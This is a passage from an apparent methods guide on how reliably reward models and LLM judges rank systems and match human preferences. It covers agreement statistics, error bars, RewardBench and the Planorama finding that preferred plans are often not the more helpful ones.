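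Zhou and colleagues' table scores eight methods, which form 28 pairs. The Llama and Gemma models order 19 of these pairs the same way and 9 differently, so Kendall's tau is (19 − 9)/28, or 0.36. It is 0.21 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0 for Llama and Qwen. Most of the agreement comes from the new method, which all three models rank first. Among the seven baselines alone, tau drops to 0.14, −0.05 and −0.33 for the same three pairs of models. The baselines' scores are close together, so noise may explain much of the disagreement.

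### Single pairs and whole systems

Kappa on single tasks and tau on systems can differ widely for the same reward models. Suppose system A's plans are better overall, and two reward models each prefer A on 60 per cent of tasks, independently of each other. They agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of tasks, which is the level expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But over 500 tasks each model is almost certain to prefer A more often, so the two will almost certainly rank the systems the same way.

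This works because errors that affect both systems equally cancel out over many tasks. Errors that favour one system remain, as in Gera and colleagues' example of a judge that is accurate on most responses but ranks one system wrongly because it consistently overrates that system's responses.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the responses of two anonymous chatbots. It compares each reward model's ranking of the chatbots with the human ranking by *Spearman correlation*, the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human choice in only 56.6 per cent of pairs, the lowest figure in the table, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, whose name suggests that it rewards length,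 matched the human choice in 59.8 per cent of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34.

LLM judges can also agree more on how systems rank than on individual labels. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots anticipate users' needs, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.35 to 0.46 on individual labels, while the Spearman correlation between their system rankings was 0.64 to 0.89.

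The rankings are not always right. Han and Kim preregistered the hypothesis that they would be, and tested it with five LLM judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of nine systems. Kappa with the human votes was low for every judge, from 0.05 to 0.30. Tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, and the median of 0.67 was below the threshold of 0.8 that Han and Kim had set. The best judges put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and the worst put 15. Some errors favoured particular systems. For example, human votes placed Claude Opus 4 seventh, while two newer Claude models, acting as judges, placed it fourth. The judges were LLMs rather than reward models, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

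The right statistic depends on how the reward model will be used. A researcher who wants to know which planner people prefer needs the model to rank the planners correctly, while one who wants to pick the best of several plans for each traveller needs it to be right on individual tasks. Training also seems to depend on individual choices. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained chatbots with nine reward models and had people compare the results. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained chatbot, and its Spearman and Kendall correlations predicted almost nothing.

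### How certain a win rate is

Another set of tasks would give a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. For a win rate w on n tasks without ties, the standard error and the 95 per cent interval are

SE = √(w(1 − w) / n)
interval = w ± 1.96 × SE

If A wins 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 70 per cent. At a win rate of 55 per cent, about 380 tasks are needed for the interval to exclude 50 per cent. In the invented example, the majority vote favoured A on three of the four tasks, but four tosses of a fair coin split 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60 per cent of the time.

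Three models that score 100 tasks produce 300 choices, and it is tempting to set n to 300. At a win rate of 60 per cent, the interval would shrink to about 54 to 66 per cent. But the models read the same plans, so their choices are not independent. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ between its choices, and all the models choose A equally often, the 300 choices are worth

300 / (1 + 2ρ)

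independent ones. That is 150 for a correlation of 0.5, and 100 if the models always agree. The difference can be large in practice. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating questions on one passage as a group, and it came out three times as large as the naive figure.

The *bootstrap*, which resamples the tasks, accounts for the correlation between the models' margins without a formula for it. The researcher draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all three models' margins for each task drawn. They then recalculate the statistic, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Drawing from the 300 margins individually would break the link between models and produce the same false precision as using n = 300. Miller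 considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is convenient for majority votes, kappa and tau.

Tasks can also be related. If the test set contains the Lisbon trip with budgets of 600, 700 and 800 euros, resampling should draw or leave out all three versions together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, resampling whole questions so that all paraphrases of a question stay together.

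Comparisons should also be paired, meaning that both planners get the same tasks and the analysis uses the margin on each. The variance of the mean margin is

SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

where SE(A) and SE(B) are the standard errors of the two planners' average scores, and the correlation is between their scores on the same tasks. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. The gain may be larger for reward models, because the arbitrary constant for each task would otherwise count as noise. For the same reason, two planners' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired margins show a clear difference.

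All these intervals describe uncertainty about the tasks, with the reward models held fixed. They don't cover the possibility that a different set of three models would have favoured the other planner, and three models are too few to estimate how likely that is.

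## How often reward models agree with human choices, and what size changes

A reward model can produce a win rate with a narrow interval and still disagree with people, so researchers test it on pairs of responses that people have already compared. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent. On choices made by chatbot users, the reward models available in 2024 got between 56 and 67 per cent.

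### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Those figures come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues that is also the source of LMArena's comparison of rankings. They sampled 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that 20 chatbots appeared about equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, they kept 16,038 pairs, with votes from 6,120 people and prompts in more than 121 languages. They chose popular chatbots already trained on human feedback because they expected the answers to be harder to tell apart. Another part of the benchmark uses checkable answers instead of votes. It has 2,555 prompts from maths, coding and other tests, each with 32 responses marked right or wrong.

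For the votes, the main metrics are accuracy on single pairs of answers, excluding ties, and the Spearman and Kendall correlations between the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots and the human ranking. Frick and colleagues also compare win rates for each pair of chatbots, and use three further metrics to check whether a reward model is overconfident in its ranking.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, plausibly the model in the Llama column of the planning paper by Zhou and colleagues, agreed with the voters in 62.4 per cent of pairs. Its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 pairs, so most errors that don't favour a particular chatbot cancel out.

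Even with a correlation of 0.88, the same model put 27 of the 190 pairs of chatbots, or one in seven, in the wrong order, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.72. The chatbots ranged from small open models to versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whereas two versions of the same planner would usually be closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

Accuracy also depends on whether people chose the shorter or the longer response. When they chose the shorter one, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right 54.7 per cent of the time and Starling-RM-34B only 39.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The baseline that seems to reward length alone was right on 59.8 per cent of all pairs but only 6.1 per cent of the pairs where the shorter response won. Chatbot users evidently choose the longer response more often than not, so a model that has learned this will do well on average but badly for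 people who prefer the shorter response, such as a traveller who would choose the short Lisbon list over the two-page plan.

### How much people agree with each other

No model can match every voter, because people disagree. We can't tell how often the Arena voters would disagree, since only one person voted on each pair. For travel plans, *TripScore* implies an accuracy ceiling of about 73 per cent, based on its travel specialists' choices. If that ceiling applied to the Arena votes, an accuracy of 62.4 per cent would be a little over halfway from guessing to the best possible result.

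The ceiling is not the same as the rate at which two people agree. Suppose that, for every pair of plans, 73 per cent of people prefer one plan and 27 per cent the other. A predictor that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen person 73 per cent of the time. But two randomly chosen people agree only

0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, people might be unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people would then agree 73 per cent of the time, the same as the ceiling. With a ceiling of 73 per cent, agreement between people must therefore lie somewhere between 61 and 73 per cent.

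A reward model may still have room to improve even if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, which is a common claim about such models. This is because predicting the majority's choice would usually match an individual's choice more often than another individual's choice does.

### Why high RewardBench scores did not carry over

Before Preference Proxy Evaluations, the standard test was RewardBench, also from 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Top models soon scored above 90 per cent, far higher than any of their scores on the Arena votes.

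High scores on RewardBench were poor predictors of performance elsewhere. Frick and colleagues found that, among the leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that people liked less. They could test only nine models, all near the top of the range, so the negative relationship may be partly noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that scores on RewardBench and other benchmarks rose together overall, but gains from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench came with better, worse or unchanged results elsewhere.

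One likely reason is that RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can spot a known fault. Some pairs compare correct code with a buggy version, and others compare a refusal with an answer to a harmful request. Frick and colleagues object that the errors researchers add to a response to make it worse don't look like the ones chatbots make on their own. A reward model can become good at finding such errors without learning which of two good answers people prefer.

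Developers may also have fitted their models to RewardBench, although Skywork's score did not fall when it removed training prompts that might overlap with the test questions. *RewardBench 2*, which introduced the successor benchmark, reports that scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for models trained for the paper. It describes this as a possible sign that developers were tuning their models to the old benchmark. The leading models were also less varied than the leaderboard suggested. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

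Both versions of RewardBench can identify a broken reward model, but they are much less useful for predicting which working model will best match people's preferences. For 17 reward models that the *RewardBench 2* team trained, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, and scores on the new version had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the Arena votes. But the team had deliberately spoiled some of them by training them on reversed labels. Without the two models that scored below chance on the new version, the correlation with the Arena votes falls to about 0.34. One of the remaining models scored 67.9 on the original RewardBench and matched 62.2 per cent of the votes, while another scored 88.3 and matched 61.1 per cent.

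### Newer tests

*RewardBench 2* is harder than the first version, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which are previously unreleased and come from people's real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four instead of two, so guessing gets 25 per cent instead of 50. This change in format accounts for some of the drop in scores.

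The category closest to planning is the one that tests precise instructions. Each prompt contains a constraint, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four responses satisfies it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked that response 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 73.1 per cent across all categories. A model that often fails to notice when a response breaks an explicit rule may well fail to notice when a plan exceeds a 600-euro budget, especially if checking means adding up costs across two pages.

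*RewardBench 2* labels responses by correctness because preferences are subjective. It therefore shows which faults reward models can detect, not how often they agree with people. A reward model's average score on the benchmark does predict how well it chooses the best of 16 responses on other tests, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. Most of those tests had checkable answers.

Agreement with the Arena votes has since improved, at least according to the developers' figures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 77.3 per cent for its main 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 62.2 per cent for the current version of its predecessor. The training data grew from about 80,000 pairs to 26 million. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In another experiment, filtering the added pairs with language models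 alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3.

If the 77.3 per cent is right, the ceiling for the Arena votes is at least that high, which puts it above the ceiling for travel plans. A test on new votes would make the result more convincing. Frick and colleagues called leakage of their test pairs into training data "a very real possibility", but said they could collect a fresh set from Chatbot Arena at any time.

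All these tests treat one response as better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead tested whether reward models adapt when the user's wishes change. They used language models to write four responses to the same prompt, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then to write a separate request to suit each response. In one example, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. The same four responses appear with every request, so a reward model that always favours one style will be wrong for most of the requests.

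The best of 24 model set-ups, a prompted language model with 235 billion parameters, chose the right response out of four 49.27 per cent of the time. The best scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, did so 49.16 per cent of the time. It judged 70 per cent of single pairs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would rank the right response above all three others only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), so 49 per cent is no worse than one would expect from the pairwise figure. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B judged 64.7 per cent of pairs correctly and picked the best of four 42.1 per cent of the time.

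Zhou and Li also paraphrased each request twice and checked whether the reward model still ranked the four responses in the same order. The best scalar model did so for 58 per cent of requests, and the 235-billion-parameter language model for 16 per cent. "Keep it short, I hate long itineraries" and "a brief plan, please" could therefore produce different rankings of the same plans. The labels are less certain than human votes, because language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people inspected only a 20 per cent sample. The benchmark also covers only wishes that the user states, so it doesn't test whether a reward model can infer that a traveller dislikes detail.

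### Larger models within the same series

Larger reward models usually agree with people more often, but the gain varies and sometimes disappears. The table shows accuracy on the Arena votes for four series of reward models. Frick and colleagues tested the InternLM2 and Athene models, and the other figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | Match with Arena votes (%) |
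|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | 1.8 / 7 / 20 | 57.2 / 62.1 / 61.0 |
| Athene-RM | 8 / 70 | 64.6 / 66.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 / 1.7 / 4 / 8 | 65.3 / 67.6 / 69.5 / 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama | 1 / 3 / 8 | 66.6 / 69.1 / 77.3 |

In the InternLM2 series, going from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters raises accuracy by almost five points and the Spearman correlation for ranking chatbots from 0.54 to 0.76. Going from 7 to 20 billion lowers accuracy by about one point, which may be noise because each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly half a point. Frick and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction when they used the models to train chatbots. People rated the chatbot trained with the 7-billion-parameter model at 1204, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter model at 1173. The 95 per cent intervals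 did not overlap. The untrained chatbot scored 1178, so training with the larger reward model brought no improvement. These ratings come from one training method applied to one chatbot, and the larger reward model did better than the smaller one on the benchmark's checkable answers, by 63 per cent to 60.

The Qwen3 series is the cleanest comparison in the table, because its four models share a family and the same 26 million training pairs. Accuracy rises with each increase in size, by about 1.4 points on average per doubling. In the Llama series, accuracy rises by eight points from 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the two smaller models are built on Llama 3.2 and the largest on Llama 3.1, so size is not the only difference.

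### Differences between families and recipes

A larger reward model can do worse than a smaller one trained with a different recipe. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is more than 40 times the size of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but it matched the Arena votes in 59.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 62.4 per cent for the smaller model. It also did slightly worse than the baseline that rewards length.

When people chose the shorter response, the model with the lower overall accuracy matched them in 62.7 per cent of pairs, more than any other reward model or LLM judge that Frick and colleagues tested. It seems to favour long answers less, which lowers its accuracy when voters tend to choose them. Length doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, since it also trailed the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of similar responses, by 57.7 per cent to 62.8. A researcher worried about plans that win by being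 long might still reasonably prefer the less accurate model.

Training data can make up for a very large difference in size. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched 65.3 per cent of the Arena votes, while two 70-billion-parameter reward models from other developers each matched 64.2 per cent. These are again Skywork's own figures.

*RewardBench 2* uses controlled experiments to separate some of the causes. It trains reward models from several base models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, alone and combined. The results below are average scores on the new benchmark, so they mostly measure correctness.

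| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

With either collection alone, the Llama model beats the Qwen model of similar size by about six points. With both, the Qwen model is ahead by 0.5 points, so which base model is better depends on the data. Adding the second collection improves the Qwen model by about nine points, while moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the combined data adds 3.3 points. Each figure is the best result from several training runs, so a difference of 0.5 points is too small to rely on.

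The version of the base model matters too. On the combined data, a reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Both have the same number of parameters, and a label such as "Llama-8B" could refer to either.

The ranking of families also depends on the test. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 77.3 per cent on the Arena votes, compared with 70.6 per cent for the Qwen3 model of the same size, although both were trained on the same pairs. When Zhou and Li tested the two models, the Qwen3 model did better, getting 70.0 per cent of pairs right against 68.0 per cent for the Llama model. The results don't contradict each other, because Zhou and Li's benchmark measures something different.

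In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), Huo, Wang and colleagues tested reward models built on all three families in the planning paper, though not the same base models. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its hidden states to predict labels for six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, two reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 74.6 and 74.4 per cent. One built on Qwen2-7B averaged 71.3 per cent, despite being more than three times as large. The Llama-based reward models with 8 billion parameters did better, at 76.1 to 79.6 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2 per cent without being turned into a reward model. Part of their lead may therefore come from the base model. The test shows what information the hidden states contain,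 not whether the reward head uses it, so it can't show which model would agree with people most often.

Reward model families can also favour different planners. *RewardBench 2* scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or of closely related models, somewhat higher than other reward models did. If a Llama-based planner does better under Llama-8B-RM than under the other two, this preference could be the reason.

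The three reward models in the planning paper, Llama-8B-RM, Gemma2-2B-RM and Qwen2.5-7B-RM, differ in family as well as size, and the paper doesn't describe their preference data or training recipes. A difference in family, size, data or training could produce a gap of several points, as the examples above show, so a disagreement between Gemma2-2B-RM and the other two can't be attributed to its size. Agreement among all three wouldn't prove that size is irrelevant either, because a difference in data could hide its effect. To test whether size matters for a set of plans, a researcher could score them with the four Qwen3 models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which differ in size but share a family and training pairs.

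## Whether the plans that score well help the people who follow them

A reward model that agrees with human votes can predict which plan people would pick, but people also need the plan to work when they follow it. In Planorama, the experiment behind the basketball example, Balepur and colleagues measured both for the same plans, collecting 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one. They then checked whether six reward models, a GPT-4o judge and the users themselves could pick the plan that helped more.

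### How the experiment worked

Half of the 300 questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that take several look-ups, such as finding the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Balepur and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, then corrected the ambiguous or mislabelled ones. Four language models wrote two plans for each question, with instructions to keep the plans brief, make the two differ (in strategy or number of steps, for example), and never give away the answer or an intermediate result. The plans averaged about three steps.

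Two-thirds of the users saw both plans before starting and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. Because they were asked about expected help rather than taste, a gap between preference and actual help can't come from their having answered a different question. The interface then gave each user one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. It showed the plan one step at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, and recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took.

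A GPT-4o agent followed the same plans, alternating between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. The reward models scored each plan as a reply to a request for help answering the question "accurately and quickly", so their input also included that goal.

### One measure from accuracy and time

To separate a plan's quality from the user's skill, Balepur and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each exam question together. In Planorama, each combination of a question and a plan counts as one exam question. The probability of a correct answer is

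P(correct) = sigmoid(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering that question with that plan, and γ is how sharply that question and plan together separate skilled users from unskilled ones. With γ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a user and a plan in place of two responses.

Suppose γ is 1, users with a skill of 1 get 70 per cent of questions right with plan A, and users with a skill of 0 get 60 per cent right with plan B. Solving the formula gives a difficulty of about 0.15 for A and −0.41 for B. Plan B is more helpful because its difficulty is lower, and its raw accuracy is lower only because weaker users tried it. Nobody knows the skills in advance, so the method estimates them from each user's results on all the questions they attempted.

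Time enters through a similar formula:

expected log time = μ + γ(β − θ)

Here μ is a baseline, and a more difficult plan means a longer time. The formula covers only correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean either confusion or persistence. The model rescales β and γ separately for accuracy and time, but the slope for β is always positive, so a single underlying difficulty has to account for both accuracy and time. A plan's helpfulness is that difficulty with the sign reversed. Comparing two plans for the same question cancels the question's own difficulty, much as a margin cancels the constant in a reward model's scores.

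The main result also held when Balepur and colleagues defined helpfulness by accuracy alone, by time alone, or by average accuracy with time as a tie-break.

The labels for individual plans are less certain. Five runs of the estimation procedure identified the same plan as more helpful in every pair, so the calculation is stable, but another group of users might produce different labels. Each plan had only about seven to nine attempts. If users answer correctly 85 per cent of the time with one plan and 75 per cent with the other, and eight people try each, the better plan will have more correct answers only about 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The times add information, but even a perfect predictor of helpfulness would probably disagree with a fair number of the labels.

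### Which plans the reward models picked

The table shows how often each reward model chose the same plan as the majority of users, the plan that helped users more, and the plan that helped the agent more. Each cell gives the percentage for maths and then for trivia, with ties counted as half. Nemotron has 70 billion parameters. The study doesn't give the sizes of the other reward models, so we can conclude little from it about whether size matters.

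| Source of the choice | Users preferred it (%) | It helped users (%) | It helped the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 60.0 / 65.7 | 56.0 / 51.3 | 42.7 / 36.7 |
| GRM | 53.3 / 64.3 | 54.7 / 51.3 | 38.7 / 40.7 |
| Skywork | 66.7 / 66.3 | 51.3 / 53.3 | 43.3 / 40.0 |
| Nemotron | 54.0 / 59.7 | 60.0 / 50.7 | 40.0 / 34.7 |
| InternLM2 | 57.3 / 61.0 | 57.3 / 52.7 | 41.3 / 38.0 |
| ArmoRM | 56.7 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 52.0 | 39.3 / 42.7 |
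| GPT-4o judge | 67.3 / 68.7 | 58.7 / 56.3 | 52.7 / 54.3 |
| Majority of users | – | 52.0 / 55.7 | 55.3 / 49.0 |
| Agent's results | 55.3 / 49.0 | 57.3 / 62.7 | – |

Each figure is based on 150 questions and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so combining the two domains is more reliable. Over all 300 questions, random guessing would 95 per cent of the time score between about 44 and 56 per cent. All six reward models scored above that range at predicting users' preferences (56.8 to 66.5 per cent), but none did at picking the plan that helped users (52.3 to 55.3 per cent).

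The users did no better than the models at picking the more helpful plan. The majority chose it 53.8 per cent of the time, which is also within the range expected from guessing. A reward model that predicted the majority's choice perfectly would have had the same success rate. The six models were already at about that level, so predicting preferences better would not have made them better at finding helpful plans.

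Noisy labels could explain part of this, but because plans were assigned at random, Balepur and colleagues could also run a test that doesn't rely on labels for individual plans. If people choose the plan that suits them personally, those who received the plan they had picked should do better than those who received the plan they had rejected. The researchers rarely found a clear difference in accuracy or speed. Because this comparison pools attempts across many questions, it is the strongest evidence in the study that people could not tell which plan would help them.

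All six reward models did worse than guessing at picking the plan that helped the agent, choosing correctly only about 40 per cent of the time. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to favour features that make a plan likeable without making it work. Length may be part of the explanation in trivia, where the models favoured plans with more steps and the agent did better with fewer. More steps also take the agent more time, which counts against a plan. But the number of steps made no detectable difference to the agent in maths, where the reward models did almost as badly.

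### Agreement without accuracy

The reward models agreed with each other far more often than they agreed with users. In maths, pairs of models chose the same plan 79 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 73 per cent for GRM and Nemotron to 90 per cent for QRM and Skywork. In trivia, the average was 84 per cent and the range was 77 to 91 per cent.

Yet each model picked the more helpful plan only about 54 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, two such models would agree on only about half of the pairs. Something other than helpfulness must therefore lead the models to the same choices. Balepur and colleagues point to similar training data, which is plausible but may not fully explain the agreement. ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in Skywork's 2024 training data, but the two models agreed 77 per cent of the time in both domains, slightly less than the average pair.

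### What makes a plan attractive

Some of what the models share can be seen in surface features of the plans. Balepur and colleagues used regressions to test five features: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of vocabulary and the readability. The table shows the share of variation that these features explain, adjusted for the number of features. The column for models combines the reward models and the GPT-4o judge.

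| Domain | Users' preferences | Models' preferences | Help to users | Help to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 12% | 37% | none | under 1% |
| Trivia | 14% | 58% | 5% | 3% |

Users preferred plans with fewer steps in both domains, whereas Chatbot Arena voters tended to choose longer responses. Perhaps people value brevity more when they are about to do the work themselves. The reward models gave higher scores to trivia plans with more steps, but their scores for maths plans did not clearly favour more or fewer steps. Trivia plans that repeated words from the question did better with both users and models, as did maths plans with repetitive wording, which may look well organised. Neither feature predicted how much a plan helped.

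The number of steps did predict how much a plan helped in trivia, where shorter plans worked better. Users were therefore right to prefer shorter plans, although the models favoured those with more steps. But all five features together explain only 5 per cent of the variation in how much plans helped, so choosing the shorter plan would be a poor rule. In maths, none of the features predicted how much a plan helped. Noise in the helpfulness labels would also lower the share of variation that the features explain, so helpful plans may have features in common that the study couldn't detect.

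It can be hard to judge a plan by reading it. One plan for answering a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works was to find his "major films". A similar plan was to find his "biggest box office hit", and most users preferred it, perhaps because the phrase is more engaging. Five of the people who followed it typed those words into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a box-office flop. Only 67 per cent of the people who followed this plan got the answer right first time, whereas all of those who followed the less popular plan did. The problem was how the search tool handled the wording, which neither a reader nor a reward model could have detected from the plan's text.

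In other cases the preferred plan was wrong. One maths plan looked orderly but led to an incorrect answer, and every user preferred it to a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

But when Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent on the least helpful plans, they found that most involved a correct step carried out badly. One plan, for example, asked users to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and someone counted six letters instead of seven. A program that checked whether the steps were correct would have passed that plan, even though this step was easy to get wrong.

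### How far the result carries

The main limit of this evidence is the kind of plan tested. The questions were short and had one right answer, and the plans were closer to hints than to itineraries because they could not contain intermediate results. A Lisbon plan with tram numbers and opening hours already includes much of what the traveller would otherwise have to look up, so its usefulness may be easier to judge from reading it. The conditions were also unusual, with a short time limit and $50 prizes for the 12 users with the best accuracy and speed.

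Personal plans depend on circumstances that the text may not mention. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of people using ChatGPT to plan long-term life tasks, reports that participants often found the plans generic and idealised. One participant wanted plans to be "realistic about my free time".

How much the plans differed may also have affected the result. Balepur and colleagues asked for distinct plans to get clearer feedback, which probably exaggerated differences in length and style and gave these surface features more influence over people's choices. With more similar plans, preferences might follow helpfulness more closely, or the plans might just differ less in helpfulness.

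The models are also old. The plans came from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B, and the reward models date from the same period. Newer reward models match the Arena votes better, but this improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on responses that could draw on stored memories about the user. The model matched users' choices only 52.9 per cent of the time, even though the users had expressed strong preferences. The test measured preference rather than benefit, but it gives little reason to expect that a newer model would have done much better in Planorama.

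### Related evidence

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the Planorama experiment with newer models, but studies of other kinds of help have found similar gaps. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier study with the same lead author, measured how long students took to learn each vocabulary word and found that the memory aids they thought would help were often not the ones that did.

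*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 243 programmers, who solved coding tasks either alone or with one of seven language models. How often they accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code was related to how helpful they thought it was, but not to how well they performed. The models' scores on standard coding tests predicted productivity, although large gains in score didn't always bring equally large gains in productivity. For users who need working code, tests of correctness may be a better guide to how much a model helps than measures of preference.

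More recently, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 people two versions of a spreadsheet agent, one that agreed a plan with the user before starting and one that began work at once. Participants preferred the version with a plan on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets had similar contents. Participants took longer with the plan, 10.4 minutes on average against 8.8, though they needed fewer rounds of corrections. The study compares planning with not planning, so it can't show which of two plans is better. Kumar and colleagues counted the spreadsheets' features but didn't measure how useful the spreadsheets were to their owners.

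Automatic judges have trouble predicting even users' satisfaction, which should be easier to predict than benefit. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who used a research assistant that adapted its reports to their interests. Users were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced. Prompted LLM judges never predicted the ratings better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The outputs were mostly profiles and reports, although the assistant also proposed lists of actions for the user to approve.

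*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) gives some evidence that higher-scoring plans do lead to better results. It had a software system answer 200 queries using either plans annotated by people or plans written by a language model. The human-annotated plans scored higher on a planning rubric and also led to better answers, with a win rate of 58.7 per cent against 33.3. But the paper compared only two sources of plans, which is weak support for a general link between scores and results, and another language model judged the answers. The rubric also covers correct tool use, among other things, which a preference score measures at best indirectly.

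### Preference and benefit as separate claims

Planorama weakly supports using reward models to predict which plan people would pick. The higher-scoring plan matched the majority's choice in about 60 per cent of cases, averaged over the six models. A large and consistent difference in win rate between two planners is therefore some evidence about preferences, provided that the models' errors don't favour one planner.

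The same scores aren't enough to claim that the plans help people more. In Planorama, choosing by score found the more helpful plan about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Showing that the plans help more requires results from people who have followed them. Collecting these results is affordable for short tasks, since Planorama cost less than a dollar per attempt.

When a plan takes weeks to follow, researchers could at least wait to ask people about it until they know more about the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their feedback, because immediate feedback can reward a chatbot for making people expect too much. This replaces the evaluator's guess about the outcome with a simulation, so it helps only if the simulation is more accurate than the guess.

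An agent can also follow the plans in place of people. In Planorama, the agent's results predicted which plan helped users with 60 per cent accuracy across both domains. This was better than any reward model, the GPT-4o judge or the users' own votes, but it is still a weak guide to what helps a person. If software will carry out the plan anyway, the developer can run both plans and compare the results directly.

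## How reward models judge long plans that use tools

When a software agent carries out a plan, a researcher can score what the agent did as well as what it proposed. The input to the reward model is then a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls (such as a hotel search), and tool outputs during a task. The reward model still turns text into a number, but a trajectory is harder to judge than a plan alone.

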